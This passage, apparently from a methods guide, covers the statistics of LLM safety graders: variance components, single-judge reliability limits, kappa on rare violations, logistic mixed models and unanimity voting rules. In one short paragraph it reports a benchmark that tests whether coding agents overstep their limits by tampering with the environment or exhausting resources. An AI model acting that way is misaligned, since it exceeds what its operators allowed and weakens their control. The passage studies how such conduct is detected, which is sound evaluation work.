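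Estimating the error variance requires repeated scores from several configurations, and it makes sense to include far more borderline transcripts in this sample than occur in practice. Suppose the error variance is 2.70 on borderline transcripts and 0.70 on clear ones, and that 5% of routine transcripts are borderline. A study in which half the transcripts are borderline would give an average error variance of 1.70. Weighting the two groups by their real frequencies gives 0.05 × 2.70 + 0.95 × 0.70 = 0.80, which is the right figure for routine use. The evaluator should also report the standard deviation for each group, 1.64 points for borderline transcripts and 0.84 for clear ones.

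The evaluator can run a small pilot to find borderline transcripts, picking those with average scores near the cut-off or with split verdicts. The pilot scores should be left out of the study because some transcripts will have split the graders by chance, and reusing those scores would exaggerate the error. The pilot should also use more than one judge model, or the study will contain only cases that are difficult for one model.

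### Sorting transcripts or comparing systems

Differences between transcripts are the signal when the grader is used to sort transcripts, for example to pick out dangerous ones for human review. When the grader is used to compare AI systems, most of those differences are nuisance variation.

In a comparison, several systems usually answer the same prompts, so each transcript is one system's answer to one prompt. Suppose that, of the case variance of 3.20, 0.20 comes from differences between systems, 2.00 from prompts that are harder for every system, and 1.00 from the interaction between system and prompt, such as one system doing unusually badly on chemistry questions. Only the 0.20 is signal, because prompt difficulty cancels when every system answers the same prompts, and the interaction averages out as the number of prompts grows.

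The 0.30 for the interaction between configuration and transcript splits in the same way into, say, 0.05 for system-by-judge variance, 0.10 for prompt-by-judge variance and 0.15 for the three-way interaction, where "judge" means a whole configuration. If a judge scores every system, its overall harshness and its harshness on particular prompts cancel when the systems are compared, but its preference for a particular system doesn't. If a judge gives higher scores to bulleted lists and one system writes in them, that system gains on every prompt.

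Kishore calls the error that affects only rankings *relative error*. By the averaging formula, its variance with n prompts, j judges and r repeats is

Var(system-by-prompt) / n + Var(system-by-judge) / j + Var(system-by-prompt-by-judge) / (n × j) + Var(repeat) / (n × j × r)

With one judge, every term except the second shrinks towards zero as the number of prompts grows. Reliability therefore approaches a limit:

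Var(system) / [Var(system) + Var(system-by-judge)]

In the example, the limit is 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.05) = 0.80.

| Prompts | Judges | Grading calls per system | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 0.611 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 0.753 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.795 |
| Unlimited | 1 | Unlimited | 0.800 |
| 50 | 2 | 100 | 0.798 |
| 100 | 2 | 200 | 0.841 |

Two judges on 50 prompts cost the same as one judge on 100, and they do slightly better than one judge on 1,000.

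### How low the single-judge limit is in practice

The limit follows from textbook generalizability theory, but its value depends on the data. Atul Anand measured it in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, using about 350,000 judgements. The study covered 42 systems, made from 14 models with three prompt set-ups each. Nine judges scored the systems' answers on a 0-to-5 scale, three times each. The prompts came from three public benchmarks and a fourth set that Anand built.

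Anand also calculated the limits for the six current judges alone, without the weak, outdated and duplicate ones.

| Prompts | Limit with nine judges | Limit with six current judges | Current judges needed for 0.80 on 30 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 0.798 | 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 0.829 | 3 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 0.918 | 1 |
| Anand's own set | 0.746 | 0.929 | 1 |

With current judges, only MT-Bench falls below the conventional 0.80 threshold, and even that is uncertain because its 95% interval, 0.68 to 0.87, includes the threshold. The scoring instructions matter about as much as the choice of judges. When eight of the nine judges used MT-Bench's own template, 1-to-10 scale and reference answers instead of Anand's general rubric, the limit on matched data rose from 0.623 to 0.798, which is coincidentally the same as the figure in the table.

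This limit also applies to human raters. On an older set of summaries, system-by-rater variance was 34% of system variance for experts and 7% to 13% for LLM judges. The formula then gives a limit of about 0.75 for a single expert and 0.88 to 0.93 for a single LLM judge. The comparison covers only one quality of one kind of text, so it may not hold for safety judgements.

These limits depend on the choice of systems, just as percent GRR depended on the choice of transcripts. Anand's 42 systems range from 2024 models to current ones. Among ten current frontier models, differences between systems made up only 2.8% of the score variance on MT-Bench. A single judge would put neighbours in the top ten in the wrong order 45% to 49% of the time.

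*MÖVE* shows the same problem on the German public-sector benchmark. The 95% intervals from ten repeated gradings are about as wide as the typical gap between neighbouring models, so *MÖVE* recommends reading the ranking as broad tiers. The tiers should probably be even broader, because the intervals come from repeated gradings by one judge and leave out system-by-judge variance.

Better prompts can raise the limit. Stanford AIMS Lab explains that a benchmark can't separate systems that pass nearly every item, and advises matching item difficulty to the systems being compared. Anand built his own set from the 38 of 71 candidate prompts on which five trial systems differed most. System variance was about ten times as large as on MT-Bench, though the interaction variance was also larger.

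Choosing prompts that better separate the systems is legitimate here because the purpose is to tell systems apart, though it resembles the factory mistake of choosing overly varied parts to make a gauge look better. However, a system's average score on these prompts no longer shows how often it misbehaves in ordinary use.

### The smallest detectable difference

Reliability doesn't tell an evaluator whether a gap of 0.3 points between two systems is real. For that, Anand uses the smallest detectable difference:

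1.96 × √(2 × relative error variance)

The formula doubles the error variance because both systems' averages contain error. It leaves out system variance, so it doesn't depend directly on how varied the other systems are. In the invented example, one judge and 100 prompts give 1.96 × √(2 × 0.0655) = 0.71 points on the ten-point scale, and unlimited prompts would reduce that only to 0.62.

With all nine judges in the analysis, Anand's detectable differences for one judge and one run range from 0.41 to 1.24 points on the 0-to-5 scale, with each benchmark's usual number of prompts. He compared them with 60 improvements from published papers that used similar scales, and the median improvement was 0.28 points. All 17 improvements on MT-Bench were smaller than its detectable difference of 0.54 points, and their median was 0.17.

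The 17 improvements may still be real. The detectable difference is somewhat smaller with the benchmark's own instructions than with Anand's rubric, and it would be smaller still with the six current judges. The formula also treats the judge as a random draw, but a paper can leave out the system-by-judge term if its only claim is that one named judge prefers its system.

The formula understates the difference needed for reliable detection. A true difference of exactly the size it gives would reach significance only about half the time, and an 80% chance of detection requires a difference about 1.4 times as large.

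Many papers compute error bars by resampling the prompts. Anand found that this understates the uncertainty by a factor of 1.3 to 2.8, because every resample contains the same judge. By his calculations, it is better to use the grading budget for more judges. With 120 grading calls per system, the best design for MT-Bench was 30 prompts, four judges and one run. A single run was best at every budget he tried, though a gauge study still needs repeats to measure the noise.

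### Comparing two answers at a time

In a pairwise comparison, the judge picks the better of two answers, so it doesn't matter whether that judge would score a "good" answer 3 or 4. Anand compared each of 12 systems with GPT-4o-mini on 24 prompts. Four judges evaluated every pair twice in each order. For the 11 systems with complete data, the single-judge limit was 0.986, with an interval from 0.934 to 1.000. Without the oldest models, it was still 0.954 or higher.

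The order of the answers introduced a new error, because a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. For one system the advantage was 25 points. The median improvement in 53 published win-rate comparisons was only 7.0 points, so an evaluator who always puts the new system first could produce a typical improvement from order alone. Showing each pair in both orders and averaging the results removes most of this advantage.

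Even with balanced orders and a reliability limit of 0.986, the smallest difference one judge could detect with 500 prompts was 10.1 percentage points. Anand attributes this to win-or-lose outcomes, which make small effects hard to detect, but his variance components suggest that the judge is the cause. The system-by-judge variance of 0.0011 alone gives a smallest detectable difference of 1.96 × √(2 × 0.0011) = 0.092, or 9.2 points, and adding prompts doesn't reduce it. Reliability was high because a 9-point error is small compared with the range of the systems' win rates, which ran from 10% to 87%.

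Pairwise comparison also can't show whether either answer is acceptable. A judge can reliably choose the less dangerous of two dangerous replies, so a release decision still needs an absolute score or verdict.

### Separating the system's noise from the grader's

A system can answer the same prompt well on one run and poorly on the next. In Anand's main study each system answered each prompt once, so this generation noise is mixed into the system-by-prompt interaction and its size can't be estimated separately. The noise averages out over prompts, so it doesn't affect the single-judge limit.

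*CyclicJudge* separates out the variation between answers to the same prompt. Five models each answered all 80 MT-Bench questions ten times, and the same five models scored every saved answer. If all the judges score one answer higher than the other nine, the analysis attributes the difference to the answer, but if only one judge does, the difference goes into the residual. The table gives the variances for each model's answers on the 1-to-10 scale.

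| Source | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 1.530 | 0.882 | 0.634 | 0.408 | 0.393 |
| Generation | 0.266 | 0.238 | 0.076 | 0 | 0 |
| Judge | 0.947 | 0.503 | 0.339 | 0.435 | 0.427 |
| Residual | 1.486 | 1.130 | 0.564 | 0.661 | 0.830 |

Generation noise was the smallest component for every model, and it was too small to detect for the two models with estimates of zero. Each judge scored each answer only once, so the residual combines repeat noise with disagreements between judges about particular questions and answers. The judges ran at temperature 0 on this benchmark, which suggests that most of the residual is disagreement. The benchmark consists of everyday questions with high average scores. A model that sometimes refuses a dangerous request and sometimes complies would have far more generation noise.

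If one judge scores one answer to each question, the judge accounts for more than 94% of the variance in a model's average. That figure overstates the effect on a ranking, because a judge's general harshness affects every model equally and cancels. In a two-way analysis of the paper's 25 published averages, one for each pairing of judge and model, general harshness accounts for about 60% of the judge variance and model-by-judge differences for about 40%. Using only the model-by-judge variance in Anand's formula gives a single-judge limit of about 0.57, close to his 0.600 for nine judges, though five models and five judges are too few for a precise figure.

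### Rotating judges across cases

*CyclicJudge* remedies this by dividing the questions among the judges without adding calls. The evaluator shuffles the questions and assigns them in turn, so the first goes to judge A, the second to judge B and so on. With 80 questions and five judges, each judge scores 16 answers from every system. The harsh and lenient judges then have equal weight, and their average offsets from the panel's mean cancel. Shuffling matters because benchmarks often group questions by topic, and one judge could otherwise get all the mathematics questions.

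If the budget allows five grading calls per question, the evaluator could have all five judges score one answer, or collect five answers and give each to a different judge. The second plan is better because it averages generation noise as well. For Llama's answers, the variance left in a question's average is (5 × 0.238 + 1.130) / 5 = 0.46 under the first plan and (0.238 + 1.130) / 5 = 0.27 under the second. Picking a judge at random for each of the five answers gives 0.37, because some judges will come up more often than others.

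The researchers then drew thousands of subsamples and checked how often the top-ranked model differed from the full panel's choice:

| Plan | 5 calls per question | 50 calls per question |
|---|---|---|
| One judge throughout | 51% | 49% to 51% |
| A random judge for each answer | 33% | 6.7% |
| All five judges on each answer | 27% | 2.5% |
| Judges in rotation | 20% | 0.2% |

Calling one judge ten times as often made no difference, as the single-judge limit predicts. On a second benchmark, of simulated therapy sessions, one judge disagreed with the panel about 20% of the time, while the other three plans never did. Agreement with the panel is also a lenient test because it can't reveal a bias that all five judges share.

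Rotation suits comparisons between systems, and works best when the same judge scores every system's answer to a given prompt. Rotation is slightly harmful for sorting transcripts. If one configuration of the invented grader scores all the transcripts, its overall harshness affects them equally, and the error in their order is 0.30 + 0.40 = 0.70. If the configurations take turns, some transcripts get a harsher judge than others, and the error rises to 0.80.

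## Graders that return pass or fail

Many safety graders return a verdict, such as "violation" or "acceptable", instead of a score. An evaluator can code the verdicts as 1 and 0 and run the usual analysis of variance. But the resulting variance components are harder to interpret than those of a score, because the noise in a verdict depends on the case.

### Noise depends on how borderline the case is

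Suppose a grader flags a transcript on 90% of calls. A pass-or-fail result with probability p of a flag has a variance of p(1 − p), which here is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The chance that two calls disagree is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%, since either call could be the one that flags the transcript.

| Share of calls that flag the case | Variance of one verdict | Chance that two calls disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 50% |
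| 90% | 0.09 | 18% |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 2% |

A pass/fail grader has no single repeat variance. Stanford AIMS Lab shows that the residual in an analysis of verdicts is the average of p(1 − p) over the transcripts, where p is the probability that the grader flags a transcript. As with scores, the residual therefore rises with the share of borderline transcripts. If the grader flags borderline transcripts half the time and the rest 1% of the time, the residual is 0.034 when 10% of the transcripts are borderline and 0.130 when half are.

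These averages are still correct for the transcripts in the study, because the equations for the variance components don't require a normal distribution. The usual confidence intervals assume one, so they can be badly wrong for pass-or-fail verdicts.

The additive model also fits pass/fail grades poorly. A strict configuration might flag borderline transcripts 20 percentage points more often than the others do, but it can add at most 5 points on transcripts that the others already flag 95% of the time. The analysis will therefore show an interaction between configuration and case even if the configuration is equally strict throughout.

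### The attribute agreement study

Factories have the same problem with go/no-go gauges, which accept or reject a part without measuring it. The car industry's manual, *Measurement Systems Analysis* (Down, Czubak and colleagues, 2010), rules out the ordinary gauge study for such verdicts and offers an alternative, usually called an *attribute agreement study*.

In one example, three inspectors each judge 50 parts three times. About half the parts are close to a size limit, where mistakes are most likely. A more precise instrument supplies the correct verdicts, with 16 parts bad and 34 good. The analyst then works out how often each inspector repeats the same verdict on a part, how often the inspectors agree with one another, and how often they are right.

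*Effectiveness* is the share of parts that an inspector judges correctly all three times. The *miss rate* is the share of verdicts on bad parts that are "accept", and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of verdicts on good parts that are "reject". For a grader, *sensitivity* is the share of true violations that it flags, or 1 minus the miss rate. *Specificity* is the share of acceptable cases that it passes, or 1 minus the false-alarm rate. An evaluator also needs sensitivity and specificity to correct an observed violation rate for grader errors.

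| | Effectiveness | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 90% or more | 2% or less | 5% or less |
| Marginal | 80% or more | 5% or less | 10% or less |
| Unacceptable | Below 80% | Above 5% | Above 10% |
| Inspector A | 84% | 6.3% | 4.9% |
| Inspector B | 90% | 6.3% | 2.0% |
| Inspector C | 80% | 12.5% | 8.8% |

All three inspectors have an unacceptable miss rate, including B, whose other two results are acceptable. Down and colleagues admit that no theory supports these limits and describe them as rules of thumb that came from people's beliefs about what would pass. They advise setting limits according to the harm a wrong decision would do. A miss rate of 2% could be far too high for a grader that looks for signs of a catastrophic capability.

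Effectiveness also depends on the number of trials. A grader that correctly flags a violation on 90% of calls has a 73% chance of flagging it in three out of three trials, but only a 35% chance of flagging it in ten out of ten. Anyone who adopts the 90% limit should therefore also use three trials.

The example has too few bad parts to establish a low miss rate. To show with 95% confidence that a grader misses less than 2% of violations, an evaluator would need to test it on about 150 violations and find no misses.

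*SLR-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for software specification, comes close to an attribute agreement study of LLM graders. Each of 39,698 pairs of a response and a criterion received nine LLM judgements, and all nine were the same for 85.8% of the pairs. Two people also labelled 852 pairs and agreed on 89.6% of them, about as often as a single LLM judgement agreed with a human reviewer (89.9%). On the 763 pairs where the two people agreed, the majority of the nine judgements matched them 95.8% of the time. This overall agreement rate doesn't show how the remaining 4.2% divides between misses and false alarms.

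### Kappa on rare violations

*Cohen's kappa* measures how well two graders agree and corrects for chance, as Krippendorff's alpha does:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the graders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned its usual number of flags at random. As with alpha, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement at the level of chance. Down and colleagues call values above 0.75 good to excellent and values below 0.40 poor.

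Suppose two graders each flag 20 of 1,000 transcripts, and 10 of the transcripts they flag are the same. Each grader also flags 10 that the other doesn't, and neither flags the remaining 970. The graders agree on 980 transcripts, or 98%. Chance agreement is 0.02² + 0.98² = 0.9608, so kappa is (0.98 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608) = 0.49.

For a safety evaluation, the kappa of 0.49 is more informative than the 98% raw agreement. Each grader confirms only half of the other's flags, and the raw agreement is high almost entirely because of the 970 transcripts that neither flagged. *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026), a study of commercial recommendations by AI systems, reports a similar gap. Raw agreement was 95.1%, but chance alone would have given 93.0%, and the paper calls the resulting kappa of 0.29 the more honest figure.

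The standard objection is that kappa depends on how common violations are. Take two graders that each have a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%, and whose errors are independent:

| Share of transcripts that are violations | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 89% | 0.78 |
| 2% | 96% | 0.42 |
| 0.2% | 96% | 0.07 |

The graders are equally accurate in every row, but their agreement falls from good in the first row to poor in the last. As violations become rarer, false alarms make up a larger share of the flags, and two graders with independent errors rarely raise a false alarm on the same transcript. The low kappa correctly shows that when one grader flags a transcript, the other usually doesn't. Because kappa can fall this way without the graders getting worse, comparing kappas from sets with different violation rates is misleading.

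In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), which tests whether coding agents overstep their limits, the judge, Gemini 3 Flash, had a kappa of 0.85 with human annotators on file-reading violations. For two rare types of violation, its kappa was −0.01 (tampering with the environment) and −0.02 (exhausting resources). The paper attributes such values mainly to rarity and notes that raw agreement was high. But with two possible verdicts, kappa is negative exactly when both raters flag the same item less often than they would by chance. The results therefore give no evidence that the judge can find these two types of violation.

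*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa for deliberately skewed test sets and reports raw agreement, prevalence-adjusted kappa and Gwet's AC1 instead. For the two graders that share 10 flags, prevalence-adjusted kappa would be 0.96 and AC1 would be 0.98, so they obscure the disagreement about flags almost as much as raw agreement does. AC1 also depends on prevalence, but in the opposite direction from kappa. *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026) compared four AI systems that searched company filings for debt covenants. When a change in which documents counted brought the share of positive cases closer to one half, kappa rose for all six pairs of systems and AC1 fell for all six.

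It is better to publish the four counts, here 10, 10, 10 and 970, so that readers can calculate any coefficient and see that each grader agrees with 50% of the other's flags and 99% of its passes. If correct labels exist, sensitivity and specificity are more useful than any measure of agreement. For example, Inspector B's kappa against the correct verdicts was 0.92, which is excellent by the manual's standard, even though B's miss rate was unacceptable.

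Kappa also can't identify the source of a disagreement. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* points out that a low kappa between two prompt wordings may reflect only repeat noise.

### The logistic mixed model

A *logistic mixed model* can separate these sources, as the analysis of variance does for scores. It adds up the effects on the log-odds scale, ln(p / (1 − p)), which has no upper or lower limit:

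ln(pᵢⱼ / (1 − pᵢⱼ)) = μ + Cᵢ + Gⱼ + (CG)ᵢⱼ

Here pᵢⱼ is the chance that configuration j flags case i, and the terms on the right have the same meaning as in the model for scores. The model has no term for repeat error because it treats each verdict as a random draw with probability pᵢⱼ.

Suppose one configuration is stricter than another by 1 unit of log-odds. It will flag an item 2.7% of the time if the other flags it 1% of the time, 73% if the other flags it 50%, and 96% if the other flags it 90%. Because these gaps are very unequal on the probability scale, an analysis of variance would attribute part of them to an interaction. The logistic model needs only the configuration term to account for them.

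In lme4, the R package from the earlier example, the model is:

```
glmer(flag ~ 1 + (1|case) + (1|config) + (1|case:config), family = binomial)
```

In *Skewed Score*, Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025) recommend this family of models for checking graders at the UK's AI Security Institute. For scores from 1 to 10, they use an ordinal version, which estimates the cut-offs between neighbouring scores. They warn that effects on the log-odds scale don't translate directly into points, and suggest simulating scores from the fitted model to see how much an effect matters in practice.

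*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) used a logistic mixed model to study when judges change their verdicts, using 100,668 altered prompts based on 972 items. The odds of a changed verdict roughly halved with each extra 0.1 in the margin by which a judge had preferred its original choice. The effect was similar for every model tested.

To calculate a component's share of the total variance, analysts need a figure for repeat noise. They conventionally treat each verdict as a hidden continuous score that falls above or below a cut-off, and assume that the noise in that score follows a logistic distribution with a variance of π²/3, or about 3.29. In the study of flipped verdicts, the variance between items was 0.66, so its share of the total was 0.66 / (0.66 + 3.29) = 0.17.

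The residual is fixed at 3.29 for every grader because it sets the unit of measurement. If one grader's hidden scores are twice as noisy as another's, its residual is still 3.29, but its other variance components are a quarter of the size. Poor repeatability therefore appears in the output as a small case variance. Ba and colleagues avoid this restriction by modelling the log-odds of the probabilities that judges assign, which lets them estimate a separate residual for each judge.

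The shares also change with the scale. Consider a grader with a case variance of 3.29 in log-odds and no differences between configurations:

| Scale | Share of variance from cases | Percent GRR |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 50% | 71% |
| Probability, if the grader flags half of all cases | 36% | 80% |
| Probability, if it flags about 6% | 20% | 89% |

Nakagawa, Johnson and Schielzeth (2017), in *The coefficient of determination R2 and intra-class correlation coefficient*, explain the gap. On the log-odds scale, the noise in an actual verdict has a variance of about 1 / (p(1 − p)), which is at least 4 and grows as p moves away from one half, whereas π²/3 is always 3.29.

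Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) argue for the log-odds scale in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*. They analysed pass/fail results from AI agents on 22 benchmarks and found that linear models generally assigned most of the variance to the residual, which absorbs p(1 − p), and too little to agents and tasks. This is a good reason to use log-odds when comparing configurations across case sets with different violation rates. But a reviewer who acts on a single verdict faces all of the p(1 − p) noise, so the probability scale is the right one for that decision. It is also the right scale for planning how many cases or calls to collect. *Intra-cluster and inter-period correlation coefficients for cross-sectional cluster randomised controlled trials* similarly warns medical researchers against putting a log-odds correlation straight into a sample-size formula.

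### Majority, unanimity and the two kinds of error

A majority vote is not the only way to combine repeated verdicts. The choice of rule has very different effects on clear and borderline cases:

| Share of single calls that flag the case | Flag if any of 3 do | Flag if most of 3 do | Flag if all 3 do | Flag if all 5 do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 0.7% | 0.01% | Under 0.001% |
| 50% | 88% | 50% | 13% | 3% |
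| 90% | 99.9% | 97% | 73% | 59% |
| 99% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 97% | 95% |

Suppose the first row is an acceptable reply and the second is a subtle violation. Flagging a reply only when all three calls flag it cuts the chance of a false alarm on the acceptable reply from 5% to 0.01%, but raises the chance of missing the violation from 50% to 87%. Flagging a reply when any of the three calls flags it catches the violation 88% of the time, but wrongly flags the acceptable reply 14% of the time.

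*trajectory-judge* (2026) tried the "any of three" rule on transcripts of AI agents with planted faults. For one type of fault, the rule raised the share caught to 36%, with a false-alarm rate of 2%. If 5% of transcripts contained a fault, *precision* (the share of flags that are correct) would fall from 0.82 to 0.70. The rule still missed most of the faults, because no voting rule can catch a fault that the judge misses on every call.

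When violations are rare, even a good grader can have very low precision. Inspector B detects 93.8% of bad parts and wrongly rejects 2% of good ones. Down and colleagues calculate that if 0.27% of parts are bad, only 11% of the parts B rejects are bad.

*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes a more extreme version of this problem at MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools. The company's graders returned 140,000 failures from 2.5 million evaluations over six months. A second model re-examined the failures and confirmed only 6% of them.

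The team revised 21 graders, each of which looks for one type of failure, such as mishandling a student in crisis or cutting off a reply. Sixteen now make three to five calls to the same judge model with the same instructions, and flag a reply only if every call does. The system stops after the first pass verdict, so grading an acceptable reply usually takes little more than one call. Split verdicts go into a secondary record called the "minority report". The team also chose a judge model for each grader and rewrote most of the rubrics so that only clear, serious problems count as failures.

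On 2,482 synthetic test cases, the number of flags fell from 4,002 to 88 while correct flags rose from 24 to 43, which raised precision from 0.6% to 49%. The revised graders also caught all 570 severe failures that the team had planted, whereas some of the old graders had caught as few as 73% of theirs.

Unanimity explains only part of the improvement. Requiring more calls to agree can remove flags but never add any, so the extra correct flags must come from other changes. In an early test on three graders with unchanged rubrics, unanimous panels of three cut flags by about 40%, while the full set of changes cut them by 98%. Rohlfs and colleagues think the new rubrics account for most of the improvement. Of the 43 correct flags, 30 came from the two graders for malformed and truncated replies, which make only one call each. The other 19 graders produced 58 flags, of which 13 were correct,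 a precision of 22%.

The earlier and later results also aren't fully comparable, because people checked all 88 of the later flags by hand, while the team used both fixed rules and human review for the 4,002 earlier ones. The team also tuned the graders on the same test cases it used to report the improvement, so precision may be lower on new cases.

The perfect result on planted failures is weaker evidence than it looks. Each grader had between 12 and 79 planted cases, and catching 12 out of 12 is compatible with a true rate as low as 73.5%. A bigger problem is that the team dropped every borderline case and kept only failures that both human reviewers and several LLM judges recognised, so the set consists of cases that LLM judges tend to find easy. If a single call flags such a failure 99.9% of the time, a rule that requires all five calls to flag it will catch it 99.5% of the time. The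 same rule would catch only 3% of subtle failures that a single call flags half the time, and results on the planted set would not show this loss.

In one of the ordinary test cases, which was harder to grade, a student hinted at self-harm during a conversation about schoolwork, and the AI system's reply didn't address it. The team rejected the candidate versions of the student-safety grader that passed this reply. An evaluator could test for such misses systematically by planting violations at several levels of severity and reporting the detection rate for each.

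Rohlfs and colleagues defend unanimity for helping analysts decide how to improve a product, but say it would be wrong for front-line moderation. It would be equally risky for a release decision in which a missed violation does more harm than an hour spent on a false alarm. An evaluator making such a decision could send split verdicts to a human reviewer. The evaluator should also let every call finish, because stopping at the first pass hides whether one call in five or four in five would clear the case.

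## Bias and drift, which a gauge study does not detect

A gauge study can't detect a mistake that all the configurations make about the same transcript, because the analysis counts the mistake as part of the case variance.

Suppose that only 2.40 of the invented grader's case variance of 3.20 comes from differences in quality between transcripts. The other 0.80 comes from a bias toward longer replies that all three configurations share, although length is unrelated to quality in this set. Percent GRR is still 44.7%. Removing the bias would reduce the case variance to 2.40 and raise percent GRR to √(0.80 / 3.20) = 50%, which would make the grader look worse even though it had improved. Counting the original grader's bias as error would give √(1.60 / 4.00) = 63%.

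A bias that is the same for every transcript is even harder to detect, because it shifts only the overall mean, and the variance components don't depend on the mean.

### A length bias that the usual checks missed

Kishore built an error of this kind into the simulated scores by making the models' scores rise more with response length than the human raters' scores did. Averaged over four wordings and three models, the models' scores had a reliability of .93, correlated at .88 with the average of three human raters, and had almost the same mean as the raters' scores. By the usual standards, the models agreed with the raters at least as well as the raters agreed with one another.

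The responses were requests to a professor for more time. The supporting phrases that make a request more appropriate also make it longer, so the human raters, like the models, scored longer requests higher. To separate length bias from this effect, Kishore subtracted the human average from the models' average for each response and regressed the difference on length. The difference grew by 0.23 points, on a 0-to-5 scale, for each standard deviation of length (about 9.5 words), with a 95% interval from 0.15 to 0.32.

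The bias also inflated the apparent signal. The case variance was 1.089 for the models and 0.871 for the human raters, and the length bias explains roughly all of the gap of 0.218. A bonus of 0.23 points per standard deviation of length has a variance of 0.23² = 0.053. Length also correlates at .38 with the average human score, whose standard deviation is about 1.0, so the bonus adds another 2 × 0.23 × 0.38 × 1.0 = 0.175, for a total of 0.228. Most of the false signal therefore exaggerates real differences between cases, which makes it hard to notice.

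Kishore suggests telling the models to ignore length, calibrating their scores against human ones, or controlling for length in later analyses. The evaluator should then repeat all the checks.

### Twelve repeatable essay graders

The same problem occurs with real judge models. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) fixed the hypotheses and decision rules before collecting the data. Twelve judge models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen each scored 977 Brazilian practice essays three times at temperature 0.7. The essays were practice for ENEM, a national exam marked from 0 to 1,000, and had human scores from online correction services. Eleven of the judges also scored 1,400 English essays from ASAP, a public collection in which two trained raters had independently marked every essay.

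On the Brazilian essays, nine of the twelve judges reached a repeat reliability of .80 with one call, and the other three needed two. Someone who studied only repeats would have approved all twelve, yet their average scores ranged from 30 points above the human average to 189 points below it. Their correlations with the human scores all fell between .47 and .56 and did not reveal these differences, because a constant offset does not affect a correlation. Setting the temperature to 0 removed between 38% and 100% of the repeat noise but moved no judge's average by more than 9 points.

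A gauge study with several judges would detect the spread between judges. The published variance components imply a percent GRR of 63% when the judge can vary, compared with 31% for repeats alone. But such a study compares the judges only with one another. The twelve judges' scores averaged 88 points below the human reference, and none of the variance components reflects this shortfall.

The quality of the Brazilian reference scores is uncertain, so the English essays are better evidence of a shared bias. All eleven judges scored below the trained raters on all four sets of essays, by an average of 19% of the score range. The two raters' averages differed by about 1%. On three of the four sets, even the best judge's typical error was larger than the typical difference between the two raters. Sunkavalli calls the judges "precise about scores that are wrong in a judge-specific direction", though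 in these data they mostly erred in the same direction by different amounts.

An offset like this matters most at a fixed cut-off. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the Brazilian essays passed on the human scores but failed on those from Amazon's Nova Lite. Sunkavalli then estimated the offset from 100 human-scored essays and subtracted it. This cut wrongful fails to 10% but raised wrongful passes from 1% to 16%, because Nova Lite still disagreed with the human scores on individual essays. The judges all predate the best models of late 2026, so these figures may not hold for current graders.

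### What a perfect grader would score

Some reliability statistics are calculated from one judge's verdicts without correct labels, and the judge's errors may not lower them. In Zhu's study, the checklist coefficient was 0.523 for an error-free answer key and 0.522 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Errors scattered at random would have lowered it to about 0.470, but it barely changed because Haiku's errors clustered. When a judge wrongly credits several points in one answer, that answer looks better than the others, and the coefficient includes this as a real difference.

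Zhu tested two more statistics that evaluators could mistake for pass/fail accuracy. With pass marks from 4 to 7 points out of 10, the judge's decisions matched the answer key on 90% to 96% of answers.

| Measure | Judge's verdicts | Error-free answer key |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that match the key | 0.90 to 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Dependability index | 0.52 to 0.74 | 0.54 to 0.68 |
| Livingston–Lewis accuracy | 0.75 to 0.88 | 0.75 to 0.85 |

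The dependability index is a ratio of squared distances from the pass mark, so it isn't a probability of being right. Livingston–Lewis accuracy treats the ten checklist points as a sample from a longer list, so even a perfect grader gets a lower score because another sample might have changed the result. Zhu proposes calculating any such statistic on the correct labels as well. This would help readers avoid mistaking 0.54 for poor accuracy, since a perfect grader can get the same value.

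Correct labels also show what kinds of errors the judge makes and where. The judge credited 10.4% of missing points but overlooked only 0.1% of points that were present. Five of the 130 checklist lines produced 25 of its 85 errors, so those lines are the obvious ones to rewrite.

### Judges that are wrong together

Adding judges from other developers helps only if they make different mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* tested this with nine judges on 1,000 pairs of sentences. Each judge decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither, and the correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. The majority verdict of the nine judges was right on 72% of the items, while independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine agreed on 319 items and were wrong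 on 9.1% of them, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

Mixing judges from different developers barely helped, since the correlation averaged 0.39 between model families and 0.44 within them. The most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different developers and had a correlation of 0.60. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46. *SynthAVE* found a larger benefit from mixing families, and its panel beat each of its members, so the value of a panel depends on the task.

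More recent judges also make the same mistakes as one another. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, the judges agreed more with one another than with the human labels on all seven sets of graded ratings. Three LLM judges also gave the same wrong answer as Jev, the decision model, in 96% of their verdicts on the errors about which Jev was most confident. The figure would have been about 50% if the errors had been independent.

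Some of these errors may be defensible answers to ambiguous cases. Several people had labelled the cases behind 72 of the confident errors, and they disagreed among themselves on 62 of those cases. But ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, because the nine judges still amounted to only 2.67 independent votes on sentence pairs where at least 80% of people gave the same answer.

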